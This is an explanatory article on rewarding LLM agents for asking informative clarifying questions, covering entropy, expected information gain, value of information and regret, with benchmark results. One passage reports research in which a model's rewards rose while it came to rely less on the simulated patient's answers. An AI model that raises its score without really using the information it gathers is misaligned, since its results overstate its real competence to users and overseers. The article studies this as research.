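# Information gain as a reward for agents that ask questions, and how to measure it when facts interact

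## Agents that ask questions and how they are trained

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work through a task in several steps. It writes to a user, searches, and runs software tools, then delivers an answer or a finished job. People often give such agents incomplete requests, so the agent must either guess or ask. Researchers have begun to train agents to ask well. One method gives the agent a numerical reward during training based on how much it learns from each reply about what it needs to know. This quantity is usually called information gain.

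### A request with the year missing

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) illustrates a common failure with a question about a table from a company's accounts. The user asks, "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" (This is the amount of past losses that a company may set against taxable profits in later years.) The table has figures for 2018 and 2019, but the question doesn't specify a date. The user means the end of 2019, for which the right answer is 73,260, but a standard model answers at once and mixes the two years into one wrong figure.

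How much asking helps depends on the wording of the question. A model guided only by a prompt asked, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated that the original question was about the operating loss carryforward, and the model gave the wrong figure, 131,028. A model that the researchers had trained asked, "Which period are you asking about?", learned that it was December 2019, and gave the right figure.

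The table comes from *PACIFIC* (Deng, Lei and colleagues, 2022), a dataset built from financial questions with expert answers. Annotators took questions that contained several conditions, such as a year, a region and a type of loan, and removed one. About 13% of the dataset's 19,008 exchanges call for a question in return. The test is clean but easy, because exactly one fact is missing and that fact is enough to answer the original question. *InfoPO* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a harder example, "book me a flight next week". That request lacks the dates, the departure airport, the budget and how flexible the traveller is, and the budget may matter only for some of the dates.

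Current models still rarely ask questions in many settings. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On its information tasks, where users leave out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. Of the 609 questions the models asked in total, 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already stated. How often agents ask also depends on the harness, the program that runs a model and its tools. In *AM-Bench* (2026), which gives agents incomplete tasks, the average rate of requests for information was 26.6% under one harness and between 8.5% and 10.7% under the others. Programming may be an exception. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic's coding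 agent stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

Agents told to ask more questions can ask many that don't help. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) tested agents that turn a user's question into a database query. Without a set number of questions to ask, the agents often stopped while ambiguities remained. When told to ask ten, they asked on average 4.8 that matched a real ambiguity, 2.9 that did not matter and 1.8 that the user could not answer. The number of questions is therefore a poor reward, and training needs some measure of how good a question is.

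### Target, belief and entropy

Such a measure starts from a description of what the agent does not know. Researchers usually model the task as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation but cannot see part of the state, called the target. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a user's preference, a diagnosis and the solution to a puzzle as examples of targets. In the table example, the target is the year that the user has in mind. The agent's actions are its questions, tool calls and final answer, and its observations are the responses it receives.

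The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible values of the target. Suppose that it starts with one half on 2018 and one half on 2019. When a reply arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(2019 | reply) = P(reply | 2019) × P(2019) / P(reply)

How far a reply shifts the belief depends on how much more likely the reply is under one year than under the other. Suppose the user mentions in passing that the number is for next year's budget, and suppose users who want the 2019 figure say this 40% of the time, compared with 10% for users who want the 2018 figure. Then the probability of 2019 rises from 0.5 to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5), which is 0.8. In the example, the reply to the vague question leaves the belief at 0.5, because a user would repeat "the operating loss carryforward" equally often whichever year they wanted.

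Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief. For probabilities p over the possible values, it is H = −Σ p log₂ p, in bits. The agent's starting belief has 1 bit of entropy, the same as a fair coin. The 80/20 belief has 0.72 bits, so the remark about the budget removed a little more than a quarter of the uncertainty. The reply "December 2019" reduces the entropy to zero.

A language model does not keep a table of such probabilities. Zou and colleagues treat the belief as a device for analysis, and Li and colleagues' model works only from the text of the conversation. Anyone who wants a number for the belief must get it indirectly, for instance from the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

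### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, the model serves as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible next message given the conversation so far. During training, the agent has many conversations, each made up of turns. A turn is one message or tool call from the agent and the response to it. A program scores the agent's final answer. Li and colleagues, for example, measure how many words it shares with the correct answer. This kind of score is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer or the finished task. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make messages from high-scoring conversations more probable.

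Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, starts several conversations from the same prompt and compares their scores. For example, five conversations might begin with the question about the carryforward. Two end in the right figure and score 1, and three end in a wrong one and score 0. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.49. GRPO subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is +1.22 for each success and −0.82 for each failure. GRPO then applies each conversation's advantage to every word fragment the agent wrote in it.

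The older method, PPO, needs a second model, about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves memory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that GRPO's advantage only ranks a response against others to the same prompt, so practitioners often sample many more responses per prompt than they would with other methods.

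Someone has to answer the agent's questions in every training conversation. Li and colleagues trained for up to 300 steps with five conversations per prompt, which adds up to thousands of conversations. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) note in *MIMESIS* that conversations with people are costly, hard to reproduce and hard to scale up. Training therefore uses a user simulator, a second language model that plays the user. In the carryforward example, GPT-4o played this part. Its prompt contained the user's vague question, what the user really meant, and instructions to reveal no figures, answer only the one point the agent asks about, and push back when the agent's question is vague.

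Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* why the simulator is strict. If it gave away the goal in response to any question, the agent would be rewarded for generic questions and never learn to ask specific ones.

Simulated users remain easier to serve than real ones. Phan and colleagues tested one agent, built on GPT-5.5, on a benchmark of customer-service tasks and changed only the user. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people and in 82.4% to 84.4% when frontier models played the user. Real users leave things out, and *Not Every User Says It All* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated this by blanking out roughly 40% of the sentences in the simulator's replies. The success rate of a small model trained on complete replies fell from 53.9% to 41.2% on a similar benchmark. Success rates from simulated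 conversations are therefore more useful for comparing training methods than for predicting how well an agent will serve the public.

### What the final score leaves out

An outcome reward measures what people want, but it is a poor way to train an agent to ask questions because it arrives late and does not show which question helped.

In one of the two successes among the five conversations, the agent may have asked for the period, then asked a needless question about the currency, and then answered correctly. Both questions receive +1.22. In one of the failures, it may have asked for the period, learned the right year and then read the wrong row of the table. That good question receives −0.82. Kong and colleagues call such cases "honorable failures". Bao and colleagues describe the same fault in GRPO, which gives identical credit to a turn that asks for a missing date and a turn that repeats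 a failed search.

When all the conversations in a group receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) found in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* that this happened in a substantial part of training, especially with smaller models. It happens when a prompt is so hard that every attempt fails or so easy that every attempt succeeds. *CIGPO* (2026) describes a cruder case, in which every answer in the group breaks the required format and receives the same penalty.

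More conversations should fix the first problem if the agent uses the replies it gets. Questions that help will then appear more often among the successes, and the misplaced credit will average out. But Zou and colleagues found that agents often do not use the replies. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with outcome rewards on two tasks, one of which was to question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis. The rewards rose during training, but the questions did not become more informative. The model got better at the diagnosis task while relying less on what the patient told it. When the researchers replaced all the patient's replies with "Unknown", the model's score fell by 10.75 points before training (from 41.25 to 30.50) and by 5.5 points after training (from 61.00 to 55.50).

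Their explanation is that two skills, asking questions and updating beliefs, hold each other back. A good question raises the score only if the model updates its belief correctly on the reply, and a model that asks poor questions gets few replies it can use to learn how to update. When Zou and colleagues kept the questions the same but had a stronger method interpret the replies, informative questions were much more closely linked to reward, so the questions already had value that the final score had not reflected.

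Li and colleagues saw a similar result on the financial tables. Their model asked for clarification on only 8.7% of the ambiguous requests when trained with the outcome reward alone.

Some methods therefore reward the agent for each question as soon as the reply comes in. If the reward is the fall in entropy, "Which period are you asking about?" earns 1 bit and "Could you provide more context?" earns nothing, however the conversation ends. The agent that asked for the year and then misread the table keeps its credit for the question. Even when every conversation in a group fails, some questions will usually be better than others, so the agent can still learn from the group. Wang and colleagues also keep the outcome reward, because an agent can know everything it needs and still get the task wrong.

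### Facts without a price of their own

A reward for each reply works well for the missing year, which has the same value whatever else the agent knows. The value of many other facts depends on what else the agent knows.

Suppose an agent has to find out where a meeting will take place. One person holds a coded message and another holds the key. Neither the message nor the key alone reveals anything about the place, but together they reveal it. If the agent's reward for each question depends on what the reply reveals when it arrives, the first question earns nothing and the second earns the full reward, whichever person the agent asks first.

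An agent may also hear the same fact twice. For example, it asks a customer for the delivery date and then asks the warehouse, which gives the same date. Whichever reply comes first earns the full reward.

In the last case, a bakery's agent must decide how much flour to buy. It can ask one question and learn that a café has added an order for forty loaves, or ask another and learn that a hotel has dropped an order for forty. Either answer alone gives the agent a reason to change its purchase, but together the two changes cancel out. An agent that asks only one of the questions will therefore buy the wrong amount of flour, though it would have bought the right amount if it had asked neither.

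## Expected information gain: the value of a question in bits

The coded message, the repeated delivery date and the bakery's two orders all cause trouble for the same measure, expected information gain. An agent has to choose its question before it knows the reply, so the measure averages over the replies it might get. It equals the entropy of the agent's belief before the question minus the average entropy after the answer:

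EIG(q) = H(T) − Σ P(a | q) × H(T | q, a)

Here T is the target and q is the question. The sum runs over every possible answer a and weights each one by the probability the agent assigns to it.

### Eight objects

Suppose someone has picked one of eight objects, four of which are metal, and the agent considers all eight equally likely. Its belief has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of entropy. If the agent asks "Is it metal?", either answer leaves four objects and 2 bits of entropy, so the question is worth 1 bit.

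The agent could instead ask "Is it the spoon?" If the answer is yes, which has a one-in-eight chance, the agent has identified the object and gained all 3 bits. Otherwise seven objects remain, with log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits of entropy, and the agent has gained only 0.19 bits. The expected gain is (1/8 × 3) + (7/8 × 0.19) = 0.54 bits.

| Objects for which the answer is yes | Gain after a yes (bits) | Gain after a no (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
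|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 of 8 | 1.42 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 2 of 8 | 2.00 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 1 of 8 | 3.00 | 0.19 | 0.54 |

The two middle columns give the realised gain from one actual answer. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) define this in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* as the entropy before the question minus the entropy after that answer. Expected gain is the average realised gain over the possible answers.

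Expected and realised gain can rank questions differently. An agent that guesses the spoon and happens to be right has a realised gain of 3 bits, three times what it would have got by asking about metal, even though the guess had the lower expected gain. An agent choosing a question can use only the expected gain, because it doesn't have the answer yet. A reward calculated from the actual reply is a realised gain, so it reflects luck as well as skill, and the luck averages out only over many conversations. The realised gain is never negative in this example, but it can be when the starting probabilities are unequal, because an answer can then leave the agent less certain than before.

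### Mutual information

Information theorists know expected information gain as the mutual information between the target and the answer. To see why, take the uncertainty about the target and the answer together. It equals the uncertainty about the answer plus whatever uncertainty about the target the answer leaves. It also equals the uncertainty about the target plus whatever uncertainty about the answer the target leaves:

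H(A) + H(T | A) = H(T) + H(A | T)

Rearranging gives

H(T) − H(T | A) = H(A) − H(A | T)

The left side is the expected information gain, where H(T | A) is the average entropy after the answer. The right side is how unpredictable the answer is to the agent, minus how unpredictable it would be to someone who already knew the target.

In the game with eight objects, anyone who knows the object also knows the answer, so the last term is zero and the gain is the entropy of the answer. For "Is it metal?", the agent considers yes and no equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. For "Is it the spoon?", the probability of yes is one in eight, so the entropy is only 0.54 bits.

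The last term matters when knowing the target doesn't settle the answer. *Intelligent Information Gathering with LLMs and Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to learn a person's taste in films but asks a question whose answer is completely unpredictable and has nothing to do with films. For instance, the agent could ask the person to toss a coin and report the result. The answer has one bit of entropy but gives no information about the person's taste in films.

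Mistaken answers lower the value of a question in the same way. If one answer in ten is wrong, even someone who knew the object would have 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each answer. The value of "Is it metal?" then falls from 1 bit to 0.53, and that of "Is it the spoon?" from 0.54 to 0.25.

The measure dates from 1956, when the statistician Dennis Lindley used Claude Shannon's theory of communication to measure the information that an experiment provides. It depends on what the experimenter already believes, expressed as a prior probability distribution. Lindley used it to choose experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now call it Lindley's measure and use it widely to design experiments (Ebrahimi, Soofi and Soyer, 2010, *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction*). This approach is called Bayesian experimental design.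 When an agent talks to a user, each question is an experiment whose result is the user's answer.

### The value of a whole conversation

When an agent asks several questions, their gains add up. If A₁ is the first answer, A₂ the second and so on, the chain rule for mutual information is:

I(T; A₁, …, Aₙ) = I(T; A₁) + I(T; A₂ | A₁) + … + I(T; Aₙ | A₁, …, Aₙ₋₁)

Each term is the expected gain of one question, calculated from the agent's belief after the earlier answers. *RE-SEARCH* (Gao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the rule also holds when the agent uses earlier answers to choose each question, provided that its choice depends only on what it has seen and not on any hidden knowledge of the target.

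With eight objects, an agent that halves the list each time gains 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 bits in three questions. An agent that names the objects one by one also gains 3 bits, but it needs 4.4 questions on average and sometimes seven.

Realised gains add up too. Lecture slides from the University of Liège describe a game in which a submarine hides in one of 64 squares, which is 6 bits of uncertainty. A miss on the first shot brings only 0.02 bits. If the first 48 shots all miss, they rule out three quarters of the board and bring 2 bits in total. A hit on the next shot then brings the remaining 4 bits.

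A question's value therefore depends on what the agent already knows. "Is it metal?" is worth 1 bit at the start and nothing when the agent asks it again. "Is it the spoon?" is worth 0.54 bits at the start, 1 bit when only the spoon and the fork remain, and nothing once the agent has ruled the spoon out. If the agent asks the same two questions in the opposite order, the total stays the same, but each question's share may change.

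A question's expected information gain can't exceed the entropy of its answer, which is at most log₂ k bits when there are k possible answers. A yes/no question therefore provides at most 1 bit on average, and identifying one of eight equally likely objects takes at least three such questions on average.

Gao and colleagues apply the limit to a game in which a model must work out the main idea of a published paper from a description of the problem the paper solves. The model may ask 100 questions, and the answer to each is yes, no or unknown. The answers can therefore provide at most 100 × log₂ 3, or about 158 bits, and may provide far less.

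A question with k possible answers that split the candidates evenly yields log₂ k bits, so questions with more possible answers can yield more information. "Which of these eight objects is it?" yields all 3 bits at once. Kobalczyk and colleagues advise against such questions when the list is long, because the user has to read every option. They prefer questions with a few answers that split the candidates evenly.

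### When a language model supplies the candidates

The game with eight objects comes with a list of candidates. An agent that receives an incomplete request usually has no list of what the user might mean, so researchers have the language model write one.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested this on a version of 20 Questions limited to animals and ten rounds. At each round the model listed 20 animals that fitted the answers so far and wrote five possible questions. It then answered each question for each animal. The counts of yes and no answers determine a question's estimated gain, which is 0.97 bits if the answer is yes for 12 animals and no for 8. The agent asked the question with the highest estimate.

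Questions chosen this way led the model to the right animal sooner than questions it wrote directly or picked from five by its own judgement. The benefit was smaller for GPT-4o-mini than for the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. Weighting each animal by the probability the model gave it did considerably worse than treating all 20 as equally likely. The researchers think this is because the model favours some animals for reasons unrelated to the game.

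The variety of the list also matters. With ten animals, asking the model for a "diverse, and representative" set raised the average estimated gain of 330 test questions from 0.46 to 0.57. With 30 animals, the difference almost disappeared.

This method assumes that the target determines the answer, so it measures only the entropy of the answer. *BED-LLM* (2025) drops that assumption. It uses a language model to estimate the probability of each possible answer given each candidate target, then subtracts from the entropy the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent knew the target.

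*BED-LLM* also corrects the model's belief about the target. In an example from Rainforth, who helped develop the method, an uncorrected model was told that a mystery person was known for the arts and not for science. Its 200 guesses contained only six different names, and 93 were Vincent van Gogh. Models also suggest people whom earlier answers have ruled out. *BED-LLM* therefore prompts the model for varied candidates, removes duplicates, and checks each candidate against every earlier answer.

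Both changes help. With the model Mistral Large and celebrities as targets, the success rates in 20 Questions were as follows:

| How the agent chose its questions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model simply asked | 19% |
| Full expected gain, with the model's unchecked candidates | 31% |
| The model picked the question it judged most informative | 36% |
| Entropy of the answer only, with checked candidates | 68% |
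| Full expected gain, with checked candidates (*BED-LLM*) | 91% |

Across six models and three kinds of target, the full measure beat the entropy of the answer by 5 to 25 percentage points. Checking the candidates made an even larger difference in this example, because the exact formula helped little when the belief it used was poor.

### When the truth is not on the list

All these estimates are calculated from the agent's list, so they don't show whether the list contains the real object. Suppose the agent lists eight objects but the real one is a ninth. It asks three questions that each halve the list, and the person answers truthfully. The agent counts a gain of 1 bit each time, ends with an entropy of zero, and names the wrong object with complete confidence. The calculation doesn't reveal the mistake, although more questions might have exposed it through a contradiction between the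 answers.

Mathematical guarantees for these methods usually assume that the true answer is among the candidates. For example, *Probe Before You Preach* (2026) uses expected gain to choose algebra problems that reveal a pupil's misunderstanding. It proves that the method will probably identify the misunderstanding after enough problems, provided that it is one of the candidates.

Gao and colleagues measured how much worse models guess when a candidate is missing. Before the game with the 200 research papers began, they gave six models a survey of possible approaches. One version of the survey included the paper's main idea, and another replaced it with a plausible alternative. Judges scored the models' final guesses on a scale of 1 to 10. Including the idea raised the score by 1.25 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 0.16 for GPT-5.4, the strongest of the six. When models asked about the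 idea, they typically did so within the first three to six questions, so they weren't simply working through the list. Weaker models could recognise a good candidate but often failed to think of it themselves.

The list of possible questions has a similar weakness, because even an agent that calculates gains perfectly can only pick the best question on its list. When GPT-OSS-120B chose among four questions it had written itself, it scored 4.57 after 30 questions, up from 4.16 when it played normally. When it chose among questions from four different models, it scored 5.20.

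Falling entropy can also mislead when the supposed evidence comes from the model itself, because the model can become more certain without learning anything. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the example of a model that starts with equal probabilities on a right and a wrong answer. Its next word of reasoning is effectively a coin toss, which moves the probability of the right answer to either 90% or 10%. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47 in both cases, but the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, another common measure of progress, falls by 0.74 bits on average.

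### How informative are the questions that models ask?

The calculation is more trustworthy for board games, because a program can generate the possible positions. For *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026) built a cooperative version of Battleship. A Captain fires at ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board and may ask up to 15 yes/no questions. A Spotter, who sees the whole board, answers them. The researchers recorded 126 games between 42 people and then had language models play as Captain.

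To score a question, they turned it into a short program and ran it on many boards consistent with the game so far. The share of boards for which the program returned yes gave the probability of a yes. They assumed that the Spotter gets 10% of answers wrong, which limited a question's value to at most 0.531 bits.

They also tested a simple aid, in which the model wrote up to ten questions and a program picked the one with the highest expected information gain. The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit and the share of ship squares found. A perfect score is 1.

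| Captain | Expected gain per question (bits) | Questions with zero gain | Targeting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.351 | 2.8% | 0.615 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.242 | 18.5% | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout with the aid | 0.469 | 0.2% | 0.393 |
| GPT-4o | 0.296 | 14.6% | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o with the aid | 0.476 | 1.2% | 0.471 |
| GPT-5 | 0.470 | 0.2% | 0.716 |
| GPT-5 with the aid | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.698 |

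Nearly one in five of Llama-4-Scout's questions could give it no new information. The aid almost eliminated such questions and raised the model's average gain by 0.227 bits, the largest improvement in the study, but its targeting score hardly changed. With the aid, GPT-4o asked more informative questions than people did but still played much worse. The weaker models had been getting useful answers and failing to act on them. When the program also chose where to shoot, by counting which squares held a ship on the most boards, Llama-4-Scout's score rose to 0.741.

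Newer agents can also choose uninformative questions. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents try to discover a hidden rule about pictures by proposing examples and learning whether each one fits. The researchers used the 20 most probable remaining rules to estimate each example's expected information gain. On average, the agents' examples were less informative than random ones.

Without a list of possible targets, the gain is harder to define. In *GuessingGame*, Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) had a model identify 858 everyday objects, one per game, with up to 50 questions of any form. They measured realised gain in two ways. In one, a second model read each answer and scored the properties the answer suggested, such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". The gain was the distance between the old and new probabilities of these properties. In the other, a program started with every object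 in ConceptNet, a public database of common knowledge, and after each answer removed the objects that didn't match. The gain was the fall in the logarithm of the number of objects left.

Games were 43% shorter when the first measure was one standard deviation higher, and 19% shorter when the second measure was. The chain rule accounts for some of this association, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. If every successful game removes about the same total uncertainty, shorter games must have a higher average gain per question, whatever made them short.

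The experiments that changed the questions are more convincing. When Llama 3.3 70B could ask anything, 94% of its questions were still yes/no questions, and it found 39.4% of the objects. When it had to ask open questions, such as what the object was made of, it found 97.4%. That fits the limit of 1 bit for a yes/no answer, though a free reply may also include information that the question didn't ask for. A rule against asking the same type of question twice in a row raised the rate from 39.4% to 80.0%.

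*Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira, 2026) tested whether reasoning in writing before asking helps a model. Each model played 120 games in which it had up to 30 yes/no questions to identify one of the world's 40 largest cities, starting from 5.32 bits of uncertainty. After each answer, another model removed the cities that no longer fitted. The information gain of a question was the resulting fall in the base-2 logarithm of the number of cities left.

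Reasoning helped most when the model couldn't see the list of remaining cities. In that setting, Qwen3-8B gained 0.41 bits per turn and won 94% of its games with reasoning, but gained only 0.17 bits per turn and won 8% without it. When a larger Qwen3 model could see the list, it won every game with or without reasoning, and reasoning raised its gain from 0.70 to 0.78 bits per turn.

The researchers also extracted the questions that the models had considered and rejected. With the list hidden, Qwen3-8B considered almost ten questions per turn and chose the best one only 19% of the time. But "best" here means the highest realised gain, which depends on an answer the model didn't yet have. With the list in view, the best candidates averaged 1.11 bits for this model and 1.40 for the larger one, although the expected gain of a yes/no question can't exceed 1 bit. Some of the "best" questions must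 therefore have been lucky guesses like the spoon, and a model that rejected them may still have chosen well.

When Qwen3-8B played without reasoning and without the list, its questions removed 4.95 of the 5.32 bits on average, so the answers had usually narrowed the 40 cities to one or two. The model still named the right city in only 8% of games.

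## Value for a decision: when more information does not help

Expected information gain weights every bit equally, regardless of how the agent will use it. An agent that books a van or draws up a nurses' roster also has to consider how bad each mistake would be. Decision theorists use a separate measure for this, the value of information. It goes back to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) and an article by Ronald Howard (1966).

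The measure compares deciding now with deciding after the answer. Let b be the agent's belief, d a possible decision, and U(t, d) the payoff of that decision when the target has the value t. The best payoff the agent can expect from deciding now is:

V(b) = max_d Σ b(t) × U(t, d)

If the agent asks question q first, each answer a gives it a new belief b_a, and it picks the best decision for that belief. The value of information is the average improvement:

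VOI(q) = Σ P(a | q) × V(b_a) − V(b)

The agent then subtracts the cost of asking, such as the user's time, and asks only if something is left.

### A bit that is worth nothing

Suppose a plant nursery's agent has to book a van for an order. It can ask whether the pots are clay or plastic. Both are equally likely, so the answer provides one bit of information. But the agent would book the same van either way, so the answer's value for the decision is 0.

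The agent can also ask whether the order includes a rare tropical plant. The chance that it does is 1%, so the expected information gain is only 0.08 bits. A tropical plant would die in an ordinary van, which would cost the nursery 1,000. A heated van costs 20 extra. Without asking, the agent should book the ordinary van, because the expected loss of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 is less than 20. If it asks first, it books the heated van only when the answer is yes, at an expected extra cost of 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. The answer is therefore worth 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, or 7.8 after subtracting the customer's time if answering takes up 2 worth of it.

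The value depends on the probability in a different way than the bits do:

| Chance of a tropical plant | Expected gain (bits) | Best van without asking | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | Ordinary | 9.8 |
| 2% | 0.14 | Either | 19.6 |
| 10% | 0.47 | Heated | 18 |
| 50% | 1.00 | Heated | 10 |
| 90% | 0.47 | Heated | 2 |

The question yields the most bits at 50%, where the agent knows least about the order, but it is most valuable at 2%, where the two vans look equally good. It yields as many bits at 90% as at 10%, but its value falls from 18 to 2, because at 90% the heated van is almost certainly right anyway.

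A question that gives the agent no information has no value, because the agent's belief and decision stay the same. Before subtracting any penalty for asking, a question's value can't be negative, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Both statements assume that the agent's probabilities are right.

The value of information would be an awkward training reward if a program calculated it from the outcome of each conversation. If the chance of a yes is 1%, the customer says no in 99 conversations out of 100, and the agent books the ordinary van it would have booked without asking, so the improvement is zero. In the remaining conversation, the improvement is 980. An agent that always asks the right question would therefore almost always receive a reward of zero.

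### Weighing an answer against the user's time

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models make this calculation at inference time, without any training. The model first assigns a probability to each candidate target. For each question on a list, a program goes through the possible answers, has the model re-estimate the probabilities given each one, and calculates the expected payoff of the best decision. The agent asks the question with the highest value after costs, or decides immediately if no question is worth its cost.

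To vary the stakes, the researchers combined two guessing games. Naming the right animal out of 100 earned a reward of 1, and naming the right disease out of 15 earned a reward of 10. The disease game was based on real conversations between doctors and patients. In a third task, the agent predicted which of three flights a user would choose, and in a fourth, it shopped for a product from a request with details removed. The competing agents either asked a fixed number of questions or asked until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. The researchers tried many settings for these agents and compared the best with their own method, which needs no tuning.

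The method matched or beat the best competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the guessing games, the payoffs minus the cost of the questions were:

| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned competitor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 (ask until 90% confident) |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 (ask five questions) |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 (ask until 50% confident) |
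| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

At the highest cost, the agent kept asking questions that weren't worth asking, which suggests it overestimated how much the answers would help. The models' probabilities were fairly accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where the payoff was ten times as large. The researchers chose the costs and used the same one for every question, so the results don't show how many questions a real user would put up with.

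None of the competitors chose questions by information gain. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach by comparing two versions of the same agent. One version scored a question by the expected improvement in the final answer, and the other by expected information gain. Both subtracted a penalty for long messages. The agents answered ambiguous factual questions for a simulated user.

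With GPT-5.4-mini, the information-gain version and an agent that asked until its entropy had fallen far enough both came close to the value version in correctness, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An agent that asks in order to reduce uncertainty has a reason to continue while the user's meaning is uncertain, even if one answer would suit every remaining meaning. With a smaller model, the value version did best at almost every penalty the researchers set for asking a question, but it came second when there was no penalty. Its advantage came mainly from asking fewer questions.

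The same method also planned household tasks, such as making an omelette, for a user with hidden preferences, such as wanting non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, it satisfied about half of the preferences, nearly as many as an agent that always asked, and it used one eleventh as many questions.

In another version of the factual task, the user could correct a wrong answer. The value agent then asked fewer questions, because it could answer first and learn from the correction. In a comparison with a small Llama model, it was the only agent that needed less clarification in total when corrections were possible.

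### Multiplying bits by importance

A simpler compromise is to keep the bits and multiply them by how much the fact matters. Sadeghi, Smith and Del Rey Fernández (2026), in *SAILOR*, did this for planning problems with missing numbers, such as a production plan with no figure for the cost of overtime. A language model turns the description into a mathematical problem and guesses the missing numbers. A solver, a program that finds the best plan for such a problem, then varies each guess and measures how much the result changes. This gives the number an importance between 0 and 1. Each question gets the score:

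score = expected information gain × (0.5 + 0.5 × importance)

The multiplier ranges only from 0.5 to 1, so it can at most double a question's score relative to another's. In the nursery example, the question about the pots would score 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 with an importance of 0, and the question about the tropical plant would score only 0.08 with an importance of 1, so the agent would still ask about the pots first.

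The researchers tested the system on 1,723 problems from which they had removed numbers. Depending on the collection of problems, it reached the correct optimal value in 5.6% to 34.2% of cases without questions and in 27.0% to 87.6% with them. Switching off the importance term lowered the average with questions only from 66.4% to 66.1%, and the released version leaves it off.

This is weak evidence against weighting by importance, because the order of the questions could hardly matter. The agent could ask up to 30 questions and asked between 1.4 and 5.7 on average, so it could usually ask about everything. The researchers had also removed the numbers that affected the solution most, so few of the missing numbers were unimportant enough to skip.

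### Ask2Decide: facts that change the plan and facts that only seem to

A better test needs facts that sound important but are not, and a limit on questions. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built such a test, Ask2Decide, in *From Questions to Decisions*. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, rostering nurses and blending sweets. The agent receives a short request and records that are incomplete or out of date. An operator, played by a person or a simulator, holds the missing facts, for example that a truck broke down this morning or that one driver has to be back by 10:00.

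The agent can question the operator and run a solver before it submits a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent may revise it twice. The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about a specific object, so the agent learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?"

A solver computes how much each hidden fact can change the best plan. It takes the problem with the fact and the problem without it, then looks for the single plan that does least badly across the two. The loss of that plan in its worse case is the fact's regret:

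regret(h) = min_x max{loss of plan x without h, loss of plan x with h}

The best plan has a loss of 0, and a plan that can't be carried out has a loss of 1. Any other plan's loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan. If the same plan is best in both versions of the problem, the regret is 0 and asking about the fact can't improve the decision.

Unlike the value of information, regret does not depend on probabilities. In the nursery example, measured in money, the safest choice is the heated van, which wastes at most 20. The regret is therefore 20 whether the chance of a tropical plant is 1% or 50%.

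Regret also distinguishes errors that change the plan from errors that change only its expected result. In the sweet-blending task, the best possible profit is $2,800. An agent with an outdated price for glucose syrup would expect $3,250 but still choose the best blend, so its regret is 0. With an outdated price for maltose, it would expect $5,110 and choose a worse blend, for a regret of 0.093. SAILOR's importance score gives the most weight to the change in the result, so the glucose syrup price would also score as important.

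The tasks contain 235 hidden facts, of which 95 are look-alikes that leave the best plan unchanged. In a task with two vehicles, for instance, the plan changes if vehicle 1 must return by 10:00 but not if vehicle 2 must return by 10:40. The wording doesn't show which return time matters, so the agent has to work out from its plan which one to ask about.

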